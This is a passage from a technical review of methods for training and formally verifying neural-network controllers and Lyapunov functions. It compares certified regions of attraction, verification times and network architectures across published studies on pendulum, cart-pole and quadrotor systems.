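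The clearest evidence for the new condition comes from networks that Yang and colleagues did not retrain. They took pendulum and path-tracking networks produced with Wu and colleagues' code and verified them again, changing only the condition, and the certified regions grew.

Requiring a decrease only in S can speed up or slow down verification. The verifier can dismiss a sub-box by showing that V ≥ ρ throughout it, without proving any decrease there. But if the designer chooses the largest provable ρ, the condition typically holds with almost no margin at some state on the edge of S. The verifier's bounds must then be nearly exact there, which takes many small sub-boxes. Sub-boxes outside S also take time, so Yang and colleagues recommend a box that S largely fills.

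### Keeping the region from collapsing

Under the new loss, training can remove a violation either by changing the networks so that V decreases along the trajectory from the violating state, or by raising V at that state until the state is outside S. The gradient follows whichever term in the minimum is smaller. Near the edge of S, that term is often ρ − V(x), which does not depend on the controller, so the gradient pushes the state out of S without improving the controller.

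Shi and colleagues warn that V can become so large everywhere that almost no state lies below ρ, which satisfies the condition trivially. In the one-dimensional system, let V(x) = s·x² and fix ρ at 1. With s = 2.3, S extends to |x| = 0.66 and covers a third of the box. It covers 5 per cent with s = 100 and half a per cent with s = 10,000. The loss is zero in all three cases. S can't disappear, because V is zero at the equilibrium. But a controller that starts as a copy of an LQR already stabilises a small neighbourhood, so training could stop there with a valid but nearly useless certificate. The proof would probably be quick too, because most sub-boxes would pass on V ≥ ρ alone.

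Tying ρ to the values of V on the faces, as Yang and colleagues do, prevents this, because multiplying V by 100 also multiplies ρ by 100 and leaves S unchanged. But S can still become thin. On the square where x₁ and x₂ run from −1 to 1, the function x₁² + 100x₂² has its smallest edge value, 1, at the midpoints of two opposite sides. The corresponding sublevel set touches both sides, but it is at most 0.2 wide and covers only 8 per cent of the square.

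Yang and colleagues therefore choose candidate states that they want S to contain, and add the term

Σᵢ ReLU( V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1 )

The loss term for enlarging S is zero once every candidate state lies in S. If the candidates all lie in one direction, S grows only in that direction. If they are scattered irregularly, S has to stretch in conflicting ways to include them, which makes the decrease condition harder to satisfy. Yang and colleagues start with states that all have the same value under the quadratic Lyapunov function of a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), so the candidates form an ellipsoid suited to the machine's behaviour near the equilibrium. For output feedback, they add a second quadratic term for the estimation error. Once S has reached a reasonable size, they can place new candidates slightly outside it.

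Shi and colleagues need no LQR. They draw random states from the box and count the share that lies in S. If the share is below a target, they add a penalty proportional to the average of

max(0, V(xᵢ) − ρ + ε)

where ε is a small margin. The penalty lowers V at states outside S and switches off once the share reaches the target. (The printed formula has the opposite signs on ρ and ε, which contradicts the description and would also penalise states well inside S.) The target is the only setting that they tune for each system, making it as large as training allows. It ranged from 60 to 90 per cent for the pendulum and path tracking, and was 10 per cent for every other system.

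The certified regions often fell short of these targets. Based on the volumes Shi and colleagues report, the certified region had 88 per cent of the volume of its box for the pendulum with strong motors, 39 per cent for path tracking with the tighter steering limit, and about 1 per cent for the planar quadrotor. The target seems to encourage a larger region throughout training, but the decrease condition can outweigh it.

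Candidate states let the designer decide where the region should grow, but they require a reference solution and some judgement. A target share is easier to set up, but it treats all parts of the box alike. When S fills 1 per cent of the box, about 29,700 of the 30,000 random states in a batch lie outside it, and the penalty lowers V at all of them, including any from which the motors cannot bring the system back. Shi and colleagues certified larger regions than Yang and colleagues, but they also trained on the verifier's bounds. Neither group trained the same system with both terms, so the difference is weak evidence about which term works better.

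### Letting the box grow

With either remedy, the certified region cannot be larger than the box. A small box therefore limits the result, but the controller can recover from only a small fraction of the states in a large one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli extend the box after training. Once their networks pass verification on the original box, the solver checks the decrease condition on successive rings around it. This needs no retraining, but it can only add regions where the existing networks already satisfy the condition.

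*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) describes a method for continuous-time systems in which the box grows during training. The method relies on a theorem by the mathematician Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function proves convergence from some part of the ROA, but its values do not reveal where the ROA ends. Zubov's theorem describes a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises to 1 exactly at the boundary. One such function is

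W(x) = tanh( a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt )

where x(t) is the trajectory that starts at x, and a and p are positive constants. The integral measures how far the state strays from the equilibrium and for how long. It is finite for trajectories that settle quickly enough. For those that never converge it is infinite, which makes W equal to 1.

For example, the system dx/dt = −x + x³ converges to 0 from any state between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0 at the equilibrium and 1 at both ends of the ROA. The sublevel set W < 0.98 extends to about x = ±0.995, so it covers almost the entire ROA. The function x² is also a valid Lyapunov function for this system, but its value at x = ±1 does not identify the boundary of the ROA.

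The first stage trains V to resemble W. The loss penalises deviations from the differential equation that W satisfies,

∇W(x) · f(x, π(x)) = −a(1 + W(x))(1 − W(x))‖x‖ᵖ

and from values computed along very short simulations. Simulating until convergence would be slow, so the program simulates about 0.05 seconds and uses the current V to estimate the rest of the integral. A separate term adjusts the controller to make V fall faster while V itself stays fixed.

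Since V estimates where the ROA ends, it can guide the sampling. PGD moves one batch of states to where V is below a threshold c close to 1, and another to where V is as close to 1 as possible. Training needs both, because using only states outside the estimated region could shrink it towards the equilibrium, and using only states inside would not expand it. Random sampling cannot provide this balance in higher dimensions. In the cart-pole experiment, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of the box, so few random samples would land inside it.

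At regular intervals, the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and keeps those that converge. It resets the box to include the furthest states they visited, then enlarges it by a fixed factor. For cart-pole, the box grew from 0.4 in each direction to between 3.6 and 13.2, depending on the dimension.

The second stage uses counterexample-guided training. PGD searches for violations only where V lies between a small inner threshold and c, and the loss requires V to decrease at the states it finds. Another term keeps V near 1 on the faces of the box and stops its value at the equilibrium from drifting, so that this training does not distort the region built in the first stage.

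### How much larger are the regions?

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* compares its method with three earlier ones, using five random seeds per system. The table gives the average ROA volume and the share of successful runs. The double integrator is a mass pushed along a line by a limited force. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the control limits. Two of the success rates, both zero, come from the paper's conference slides.

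| System | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | – | 18, 60% | 130, 60% | 303, 100% |
| Pendulum, strong | 61, 100% | 71, 100% | 488, 80% | 2,947, 100% |
| Pendulum, weak | – | 217, 60% | 306, 40% | 1,169, 100% |
| Path tracking, strong | 9, 100% | 24, 100% | 15, 60% | 122, 100% |
| Cart-pole | 0.021, 100% | 0% | 0.93, 20% | 306, 100% |
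| PVTOL | – | – | 50, 80% | 19,100, 100% (PGD only) |
| Planar quadrotor | 0% | 2.3, 100% | 45, 80% | 6.6 million, 100% (PGD only) |

The abstract of *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports regions 5 to 150,000 times as large as those from earlier methods. The gain is smaller for some systems, such as the double integrator, where the average region is only 2.3 times as large as the best earlier one. The 150,000 figure comes from the planar quadrotor. Earlier methods proved their regions for that system, but the two-stage method's success on the two six-dimensional systems in the table means only that a strong PGD search found no violation. On a quadrotor in three dimensions, with twelve state variables, PGD did find violations, and the evidence for that region is more than a million simulated trajectories that all converged.

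For the smaller systems, where the two-stage regions are also proven, the fixed boxes of the earlier methods explain much of the gap. Shi and colleagues trained the pendulum in a box with an area of 576 and certified about 85 per cent of it in these runs. Certifying the whole box would still have covered only a fifth of the area of the two-stage region. Their cart-pole box has a volume of 16, compared with 306 for the two-stage region. Some of the extra volume may have little practical value, because the pendulum's box grew to 30 radians on either side, nearly five full turns, and the region may therefore count the same physical position several times. The earlier methods also work in discrete time, while the two-stage method works in continuous time.

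The two-stage method succeeded with every seed on every system, without starting from an LQR. Further runs on cart-pole and the planar quadrotor suggest that this success depended on both stages. No run produced a controller that passed even the trajectory test when random sampling replaced the guided batches or when counterexample-guided training was used alone. The first stage alone always produced a controller that passed the trajectory test, but never one that passed the PGD search. All these variants kept the growing box, so its separate contribution is unknown.

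The larger regions were not easier to verify. α,β-CROWN verified the strong pendulum in 3.6 seconds, compared with 25 minutes for dReal, but the cart-pole proof took 21 hours. Shi and colleagues needed 68 seconds for their much smaller cart-pole region in discrete time. Part of the difference comes from continuous time, where the verifier must bound products of the gradient of V and the velocity, which linear bounds approximate poorly. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation proved only that trajectories cannot leave one sublevel set, not that they converge.

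These times would have been longer with the usual bisection over thresholds. The verifier in *Two-Stage Learning* adjusts the thresholds as it runs. When it finds a state that violates the condition, it raises the inner threshold or lowers the outer one, whichever is closer, just enough to exclude that state. The condition then covers fewer states, so every sub-box that has already passed still passes.

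### Machines whose behaviour changes

A rocket loses mass as it burns fuel, and a drone meets changing winds. In *Neural-NPV Control*, Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026) train a controller and a Lyapunov function V that both take such changing parameters as additional inputs. V must then decrease for every permitted value of the parameters and every permitted rate at which they change.

Their training also has two stages. The first uses the old condition, which requires a decrease over the whole region of interest, but ends once fewer than 1 per cent of the states found by PGD violate it and the collection of counterexamples stops growing. It can therefore provide a starting point even where removing every violation is impossible. The second uses the new condition, which requires a decrease only at states where V stays below ρ for all parameter values. A further term lowers the average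 of V over random states to stop this smaller region from shrinking. Unlike the terms of Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, it has no cut-off, so it keeps lowering V at states that are already inside.

Niloy and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with a motor of varying strength and on a quadrotor under changing disturbance forces. They simulated a million trajectories from each estimated region, and all converged, although each system followed only one prescribed path of parameter changes. They did not attempt a formal proof. Whether a state belongs to the region depends on the largest value of V over all parameters, and existing verifiers do not directly support such a condition. PGD found violations at about 1 per cent of a million adversarial samples for each system, so the decrease condition does not hold throughout either region.

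## Do smaller or more structured networks make the proof easier?

A loss adjusts only the weights of the networks, but their size and form, which the designer chooses beforehand, also affect the proof. A network with fewer neurons gives the verifier fewer operations to bound, and a well-chosen formula can satisfy some of the Lyapunov conditions for any weights, so those conditions don't have to be proved separately. Even a small network can need a long proof, though. The toy system's controller has two neurons whatever the value of k, but its proof by interval arithmetic is much longer when k is large.

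### Controllers as large as the verifier allows

Chang and colleagues describe their controllers as almost always linear, meaning a single matrix of gains, while their Lyapunov function V is a network with two layers of tanh units. They cite reinforcement-learning experiments in which linear controllers handled difficult tasks, so they may not have needed a larger controller. Their verifier also couldn't have handled many more neurons. Yang and colleagues attribute the simple controllers in SMT-based work to the solvers, which struggle when the controller, the physics and V are nested inside one another.

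dReal can struggle without any neural network at all. Wu and colleagues gave it an LQR for cart-pole with its quadratic Lyapunov function, leaving out a small box of half-width 0.1 around the equilibrium. For an outer box of half-width 0.16, dReal returned a counterexample. For 0.15, it returned nothing within two hours. The four-dimensional physics must account for much of that difficulty, and the margin was probably thin, since dReal had just reported a violation slightly further out.

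MILP made it practical to verify neural controllers. In 2021 Dai and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first method that trains a neural controller and a neural Lyapunov function together and proves the result. In Wu and colleagues' training program, every cart-pole run succeeded with the MILP solver, in 0.9 hours on average, but none succeeded within two hours with dReal. In path tracking with dReal, every run that started from a reinforcement-learning controller with two hidden layers of eight neurons hit the ten-minute limit, whereas 60 per cent of runs that started from the linear LQR controller succeeded. dReal may therefore perform worse when the initial controller is nonlinear, though Wu and colleagues did not examine the cause.

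Yang and colleagues, who verify with α,β-CROWN, list these sizes:

| System | State dimensions | Controller | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, path tracking | 2 | Four layers of 8 neurons | Network with layers of 16, 16 and 8 |
| Pendulum, output feedback | 4 | Three layers of 8 | Quadratic |
| Quadrotor | 6 | Two layers of 8 | Quadratic |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Two layers of 8 | Quadratic |

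Shi and colleagues reused these architectures, with eight neurons per hidden layer, four layers for the pendulum and path tracking, and two for the other systems. The hardest systems therefore have the smallest networks, and the controller for the six-dimensional quadrotor has only about 150 weights and biases.

Yang and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it may come from how the verifier works. An extra neuron adds little work per box of states, but wherever it is undecided, it loosens the bounds and the verifier has to split more boxes. That extra splitting is feasible in two dimensions, but in eight there are already billions of boxes.

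Even these small networks are hard to verify. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included two of the quadrotor models as a benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, drew random sub-regions of the box and adjusted their size until the difficulty suited the time limit, instead of asking competitors for a proof over the whole box.

Because the decrease condition contains V at both x and x', a neuron in V can add two 0–1 variables to a MILP, while a neuron in the controller can add only one. *Hyperlyve* proves that checking a V made of linear pieces is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Its program lists all the linear pieces of a ReLU network in parallel, more than 150 times faster than competing tools. Such speedups can make it practical to verify larger networks, but they don't change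 the worst-case complexity.

### Properties that need no proof

Besides the correct resting command u*, Dai and colleagues and Yang and colleagues build the motor limits into the controller:

π(x) = clamp( φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*, u_min, u_max )

Here φ is the network, and clamp replaces any value beyond a motor limit by the limit itself. Clamping fits the verifiers, because two ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

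clamp(v) = u_min + ReLU(v − u_min) − ReLU(v − u_max)

If the control command stays at its limit throughout a box, the verifier can bound it exactly. However, this makes training harder, because a small change in the controller's weights does not change the command at those states, so the violation loss can reduce violations there only by changing V.

Wu and colleagues offer a simpler method for machines whose resting command is zero. They leave out all the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds, so a ReLU network outputs zero at zero. Doubling the state also doubles the network's output, so before clamping, the controller's response along any given direction is proportional to the size of the deviation. They used a V without biases for cart-pole, which means all its sublevel sets have the same shape. They acknowledge that leaving out biases makes the networks less flexible.

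Positivity took longer to build in. Dai and colleagues guarantee that V is zero at the equilibrium with

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(x*) + ‖R(x − x*)‖₁

but this V can still be negative. Suppose the state is a single number, the equilibrium is 0, R = 1 and φ falls with slope −3 around 0. Then V(x) = −3x + |x|, which is −2x for positive x. Dai and colleagues therefore need a second MILP to prove positivity. Yang and colleagues put absolute-value bars around the difference φ(x) − φ(x*). In the example V becomes 4|x|, and the second proof is unnecessary for any weights.

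A positive V can still have a local minimum away from x*. This may happen at a distant state where φ equals φ(x*), because the first term is zero there. A continuous trajectory cannot leave a local minimum while V decreases, so training has to remove it. Some architectures rule out these extra minima from the start. An input-convex network has non-negative weights on the connections between its layers, which makes its output a convex function of the state, and a suitable V built from it has a single minimum. The drawback is that the sublevel sets of V must also be convex.

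### Six forms of V with the same controller

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested whether such structure helps. They trained the same controller, with 177 parameters, alongside six forms of V. The parameter count fits three hidden layers of eight neurons. Each neural V had between 321 and 342 parameters:

- **Ordinary network:** V(x) = g(x) − g(0), where g is a ReLU network. The solver has to prove positivity.
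- **Ordinary network, made positive:** V(x) = ReLU(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁.
- **Convex network with absolute values:** the same formula with an input-convex network in place of g.
- **Convex network with squares:** as before, but with ε‖x‖² as the last term.
- **PLNet (Polyak-Łojasiewicz network):** V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where the network G changes the distance between any two states by a factor of at least μ and at most ν. This V has no dips.
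- **Quadratic:** V(x) = xᵀPx with a fixed matrix P, so that only the controller trains.

Each form had five runs on the pendulum and five on path tracking, with different random seeds and a 15-minute limit per run. In the table, "area" is the certified area before the solver extends the region, and "time" covers joint training and certification. For the quadratic V, the time covers all training after the controller has imitated the LQR. Every path-tracking run succeeded.

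| Form of V | Pendulum: area | Rounds | Time | Success | Path tracking: area | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 ± 16 | 5.4 | 93 ± 45 s | 100% | 9.8 ± 3.6 | 5.4 | 85 ± 80 s |
| Ordinary, made positive | 25 ± 24 | 9.4 | 152 ± 36 s | 100% | 7.4 ± 3.6 | 7.2 | 98 ± 89 s |
| Convex, absolute values | 50 ± 18 | 5.4 | 93 ± 91 s | 100% | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 3.4 | 56 ± 34 s |
| Convex, squares | 34 ± 22 | 5.3 | 187 ± 73 s | 80% | 9.3 ± 2.9 | 4.2 | 102 ± 126 s |
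| PLNet | 132 ± 11 | 1.0 | 57 ± 10 s | 100% | 13.6 ± 0.9 | 1.4 | 71 ± 30 s |
| Quadratic | 60 | 1.0 | 11 ± 1 s | 100% | 12.1 | 1.0 | 11 ± 1 s |

PLNet certified the largest area on both systems, and on the pendulum it passed the first check with every seed. Its individual checks were probably no faster. A round of training and checking on the pendulum took 57 seconds with PLNet and about 17 with the ordinary network. Training V alone for 500 epochs took 36 seconds for PLNet and 7 for the ordinary network. If joint training took about as long, each check took roughly 20 seconds for PLNet and 10 for the ordinary network. PLNet's advantage was that training rarely had to start again, but the whole procedure, including extending the region afterwards, still took 259 seconds with PLNet and 243 with the ordinary network.

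Making the ordinary network positive by design left the solver with only one of the two conditions to check, but those runs needed more rounds on both systems and certified a smaller area. One possible cause is the outer ReLU. Wherever g(x) is below g(0), the network adds nothing to V and gets no gradient, so training cannot reshape V there. Yang and colleagues use an absolute value instead, which has no such flat region, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli did not test it.

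The two convex forms give the most direct comparison because they differ only in the small last term. Squares turn the solver's linear objective into a quadratic one, which is generally harder to optimise. On the pendulum, joint training and certification took twice as long with squares as with absolute values, although the number of rounds was almost the same, and one of the five runs with squares failed. The table counts that run as zero area but leaves it out of the average time, so it may understate the difference in time. With five seeds and such wide spreads, most of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

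### How steep may V be?

The factors μ and ν keep a PLNet between two bowls:

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²

This guarantees a minimum size for the certified region once the decrease condition holds over the box. If the box has half-width d, V is at least μ²d²/2 everywhere outside it, so the designer can set the threshold just below that value. Every state closer to the equilibrium than μd/ν is then inside the sublevel set, because of the upper bound on V. For the pendulum, with d = 12 and μ = 0.5, the guaranteed area is 113 if ν = 1 but only 0.4 if ν = 16.

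Ledesma Martin and Pauli kept μ at 0.5 and varied ν, with one seed and no time limit.

| ν | Pendulum: area | Rounds | Time | Path tracking: area | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 3 | 166 s | 15.3 | 1 | 45 s |
| 2 | 147 | 1 | 74 s | 10.9 | 1 | 46 s |
| 4 | 97 | 1 | 101 s | 12.8 | 1 | 47 s |
| 8 | 84 | 1 | 152 s | 11.7 | 1 | 50 s |
| 16 | 64 | 1 | 162 s | 10.4 | 2 | 867 s |

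On path tracking, joint training and certification took 45 to 50 seconds at every bound except the loosest, where it took 867, just under the 15-minute limit of the main comparison. The pendulum's total times follow no steady trend, because the tightest bound needed three rounds. Its time per round rises with each increase in ν, from 55 seconds at ν = 1 to 162 at ν = 16. A steeper V may therefore make each round slower, while a very tight bound may make it harder for training to find a V that passes, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli warn. Each setting was run with only one seed, which is too few to establish either effect.

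The effect of a smoothness bound on the Lyapunov function V may depend on the system being controlled. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, loosening the bound from 0.5 to 1 lengthened the decrease check for a robot arm from 5.1 to 9.5 hours on a graphics processor, while the check for a pendulum took about 0.7 seconds at every setting.

### Quadratic or neural V?

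The quadratic V was by far the quickest in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's comparison, even though it gives the solver a quadratic objective. It had an advantage because V was fixed. Its certified area was the second largest on both systems, after PLNet's. When the solver then extended the regions without retraining, PLNet reached an average area of 821 on the pendulum, compared with 324 for the quadratic V. On path tracking the order reversed, with 56 for the quadratic V and 24 for PLNet. A more expressive V can closely fit the region it was trained on and still stop decreasing just outside it.

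The sublevel sets of a quadratic V are always ellipsoids, so they can't closely fit a long, curved region of attraction. Yang and colleagues certified both quadratic and neural V for the pendulum and path tracking with weak motors. They consider neural functions more expressive and quadratic ones often easier to train and interpret, but they give no verification times for these comparisons. For an output-feedback pendulum with stronger motors, they used a neural V on a box with about four times the volume of the box used for the quadratic V. They do not say whether a quadratic V would also have passed verification on the larger box.

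Yang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both chose a quadratic V for the systems with six or more dimensions. Their verified quadrotor results therefore show what a neural controller can achieve with a simple V, but not whether a neural V of the same dimension could be verified with a practical amount of computation.

### Tiny networks and a better start

*Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic* (Abdelgawad, El Mabsout et al., 2026) uses still smaller controllers, with hidden layers of three and two neurons for a pendulum and four and three for a path-following vehicle. Its Lyapunov function V comes from *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024). V is a sum of increasing piecewise-linear functions, each depending on how far the state has moved in one fixed direction. The directions surround the equilibrium, so V rises along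 every ray away from it and has no other minimum. Only the decrease condition remains to be enforced, and the 2024 paper does this by min-max training, with a MILP run before every weight update.

Abdelgawad and colleagues put a cheap training stage in front of that loop. It simulates short trajectories of up to 15 steps and gives each goal a score between 0 and 1. One goal is that V falls by a target amount over the trajectory. Others are that the pendulum stays upright and uses little torque. Fulfillment priority logic, a scheme for combining such goals, merges the scores f₁ to f_n with a power mean:

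( (f₁ᵖ + … + f_nᵖ) / n )^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the worst score, so saving torque does less to offset a rising V. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, but their power mean is 0.3 as p approaches 0 and 0.14 for p = −2.

This first stage cut the average training time over five trials by about 95 per cent for the pendulum, from 33 minutes 56 seconds to 1 minute 48 seconds, and by about 94 per cent for the vehicle, from 4 minutes 1 second to 15 seconds. The controllers also settled faster, with the pendulum's average settling time falling from 60.6 to 13.8 seconds.

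These savings are in training time, including the MILP loop. Abdelgawad and colleagues report that the loop needed fewer iterations, but they give neither the number of iterations nor the time of the final proof, so a single proof may have taken as long as before. Both versions used the same networks, so the experiment does not test whether smaller or more structured networks make the proof easier. It measures how much a better starting point helps a training loop that calls a solver at every step.

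### What does a small controller cost?

A controller with few neurons can express fewer control laws, and the best one for a large region may not be among them. It is unknown how much this shrinks the certified region, because none of these joint-training experiments changed only the size of the controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied V but kept the same controller, while Yang and colleagues changed the controller, the form of V and the machine together.

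Indirect evidence suggests that network size was not the main limit on the certified region for the quadrotor. Shi and colleagues used Yang and colleagues' architecture but changed the training, and they certified a region about 16 times as large, in a box twice as large. The small controller could evidently stabilise far more states than the first method had certified, though a larger one might have done better still.

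*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) varied the depth and width of the network for V, as well as the size of the region, for systems without a trainable controller. According to the paper, a network with few neurons may be too inflexible to provide a Lyapunov function over a large region. Additional layers looked promising but made verification harder to scale.

*Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) timed proofs for linear systems under ReLU controllers with one hidden layer, varying the number of neurons and the state dimension, but it took each controller as given. Such timings show how much extra neurons slow the proof when the weights are fixed. In joint training, extra neurons could also give the optimiser more ways to find a controller with a short proof, which would counteract the slowdown. Separating the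 two effects would require training controllers of several sizes with the same loss and V on the same machine, then comparing verification times at equal certified area.

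## Do fewer undecided ReLUs speed up mixed-integer verification?

A mixed-integer solver has to choose between cases only for undecided ReLUs, whose input can take either sign, so the number of neurons sets only an upper limit on its work. Training can reduce the number of undecided ReLUs without removing any neurons. The idea comes from image classification, where Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) cut solving times by a factor of up to 13 in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. The benefit for controllers and Lyapunov functions has so far only been inferred, and some of the reasoning from image classification does not apply to them.

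### One choice per undecided unit

Suppose a ReLU's input y lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The MILP describes the output w with a 0–1 variable a and four inequalities:

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ y,  w ≤ u·a,  w ≤ y − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes w ≤ y, which together with w ≥ y forces w = y. If a = 0, w ≤ 0 and w ≥ 0 force w = 0. Together, the two cases reproduce the ReLU exactly. A unit with a settled sign needs neither a nor the inequalities, because it is described by w = y if l ≥ 0 and by w = 0 if u ≤ 0.

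The solver begins with an easier problem in which a may take any value between 0 and 1. At y = 0, this relaxed unit can output anything from 0 to −lu/(u − l), although the true output is 0. With bounds of −1 and 1 the error can reach 0.5, and with bounds of −10 and 10 it can reach 5. If the relaxed problem rules out a violation, the solver is finished. Otherwise it picks one variable and works on two versions of the problem, one with that variable fixed at 0 and the other with it fixed at 1. Loose bounds can make a settled unit look undecided, and they also weaken the relaxation of units that really are undecided.

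In the pendulum networks of Yang and colleagues, the controller has 4 × 8 = 32 units and V has 16 + 16 + 8 = 40. An MILP would evaluate V twice, so it would need up to 32 + 2 × 40 = 112 variables for the ReLUs. Clamping the single motor command adds 2. The three absolute values in V each need one variable per evaluation, which adds 6. The total of 120 variables has about 10³⁶ combinations.

Most of those combinations cannot occur. In an example from *Hyperlyve*, V has eight ReLUs and the state has two dimensions. Eight 0–1 variables have 256 combinations, but the lines where the units switch divide the box into only 16 regions. The *Hyperlyve* program checks each region separately. Within a region, every unit of V is fixed as active or inactive, so only the closed-loop dynamics are still nonlinear. An MILP solver has to rule out the impossible combinations during its search, so the number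 of variables is at best a rough guide to solving time.

### Smaller boxes and tighter bounds

Smaller boxes narrow the range of every unit's input, so fewer units stay undecided, but there are more boxes to check. If each extra undecided unit doubled the solving time, as it can in the worst case, halving a box would save time once each half had at least two fewer undecided units. Real solvers skip much of the search tree, so halving a box usually has to settle more units than that to save time.

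How many ReLUs splitting settles depends heavily on the dimension, so splitting works well for a pendulum but poorly for a quadrotor. For example, suppose the region is a cube-shaped box centred on the equilibrium, and a first-layer unit gives every state variable the same weight and switches at the equilibrium. In two dimensions, 20 slices along each axis make 400 cells, and the unit is undecided on 20 of them, or 5 per cent. In six dimensions, only 4 slices along each axis make 4,096 cells, and the unit is undecided on 2,584 of them, or 63 per cent.

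Tighter bounds can leave fewer units undecided without adding more boxes. Dai and colleagues mention three ways to compute bounds: interval arithmetic, linear programming, and a small MILP for each unit. The MILP gives the tightest bounds but takes the most computation. The choice matters most in deep layers. In the third layer of one of Xiao and colleagues' image classifiers, interval arithmetic left an average of 33.5 units undecided, while the verifier's own bounds left 14.7. The counts were almost equal in the first two layers. In a closed loop, the second copy of V comes after the controller and the physics, so all its units are deep in this sense.

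Weak motors can make verification easier. If the bounds show that the command stays at its limit throughout a cell, the command is constant there, so the solver can drop all the controller's variables.

### A network for the physics, or linear bounds

Dai and colleagues also use 0–1 variables for the network they fitted to the physics. The table lists the sizes of their hidden layers. The last column gives the maximum number of 0–1 variables for the networks in the decrease condition, counting V twice.

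| System | Physics | Controller | V | Most variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 46 |
| Planar quadrotor | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 72 |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 116 |

The fitted network has to represent the motion of a quadrotor with twelve state dimensions using twenty units, and the proof holds for that network, not for the equations it approximates.

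On a small box, training for the planar quadrotor took about as long with either method. It took 948 seconds with a growing training set, excluding two runs that reached a six-hour limit, and 1,005 seconds with min-max training. The size of the box mattered more. Both methods converged within 20 minutes with tilts of up to 18 degrees, but took a day with tilts of up to 90 degrees. The maximum number of variables was the same for both ranges. More undecided units and looser bounds would explain part of the slowdown, though the control task was also harder. In simulations with the true equations, the controller reached the target from 9,996 of 10,000 random starts, compared with 8,078 for an LQR.

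A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) uses the same technique. It replaces the planar quadrotor's equations with a shallow ReLU network, so that ReLUs are the only nonlinearity. Competitors must prove the Lyapunov condition on random rings where V lies between two values.

Wu and colleagues keep the true equations. They divide the box into cells and, on each cell, bound every component of the next state x' between two linear functions. If a component is convex, for example, a chord gives the upper bound and a tangent the lower one. The MILP then searches the cell for a state that violates the condition when x' may lie anywhere between the bounds. If there is none, the condition holds under the true equations throughout the cell. If the solver returns a state that satisfies the condition under the true equations, the program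 splits that cell and tries again. To save time during training, it first rechecks only the cells that failed and checks the full set once those pass.

The cells are chosen based on each system's physics rather than on its controller's ReLUs. For cart-pole, only the pole's angle and angular speed are divided, mostly into intervals of 0.1, giving about 400 cells on a box from −1 to 1. Every cell still spans the full range of the cart's position and speed, so ReLUs that respond strongly to those two variables tend to stay undecided. PVTOL has 512 cells, divided along four of its six dimensions.

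The encoding of Wu and colleagues also makes little use of settled units. They use interval arithmetic to find the largest magnitude M that any layer's values can reach, then give every ReLU the bounds −M and M. These bounds are sound, but as written they leave every unit undecided, and a unit that ranges from −1 to 1 gets the loose relaxation of one that ranges from −M to M. The solver's preprocessing may tighten some of these bounds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the same cells but compute separate bounds for every unit and omit the variable for any unit whose sign is settled. Nobody has timed the two encodings on the same networks. A loss that settles ReLUs would suit the later encoding much better.

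Even so, Wu and colleagues' method found much larger regions of attraction than earlier work. When they ran Chang and colleagues' method on the pendulum with a torque limit, only 20 per cent of runs succeeded, and the region's area averaged 13 in 519 seconds, compared with 61 in about 8 seconds for their own method. On path tracking, Chang and colleagues' method averaged at most 1.4, compared with 8 or 9 for the new one. Part of the gap comes from the regions of interest, since on the pendulum the older method worked on discs with a radius of at most 6 and the new method on a box from −12 to 12. The older method was also designed for continuous time.

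On cart-pole, none of the four earlier methods tested produced a proof. The paper's own method did, but the region it verified had an average volume of only 0.021 in a box of volume 16. On PVTOL, the method took 13 hours on average to verify a volume of 0.011 out of 64, and Yang and colleagues later found that the code had skipped parts of the box.

### Training image classifiers for settled units

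Xiao and colleagues used an MILP solver to try to prove that no small change to an image could fool a classifier. The solver searched for a change that did, with each pixel allowed to change by at most a fixed amount ε. After ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately misleading images, the solver could complete the proof for only 19 per cent of handwritten digits when given an hour for each.

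Their stability loss adds the following term for each ReLU:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The term is close to −1 when u and l have the same sign, because their product is positive, and it rises towards 1 when the unit is undecided and the product is negative. For an undecided unit, gradient descent lowers u and raises l, and the bound closer to zero moves faster. If l = −2 and u = 0.5, u falls four times as fast as l rises, so the unit moves towards being permanently off. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications and is therefore fast enough to repeat at every training step.

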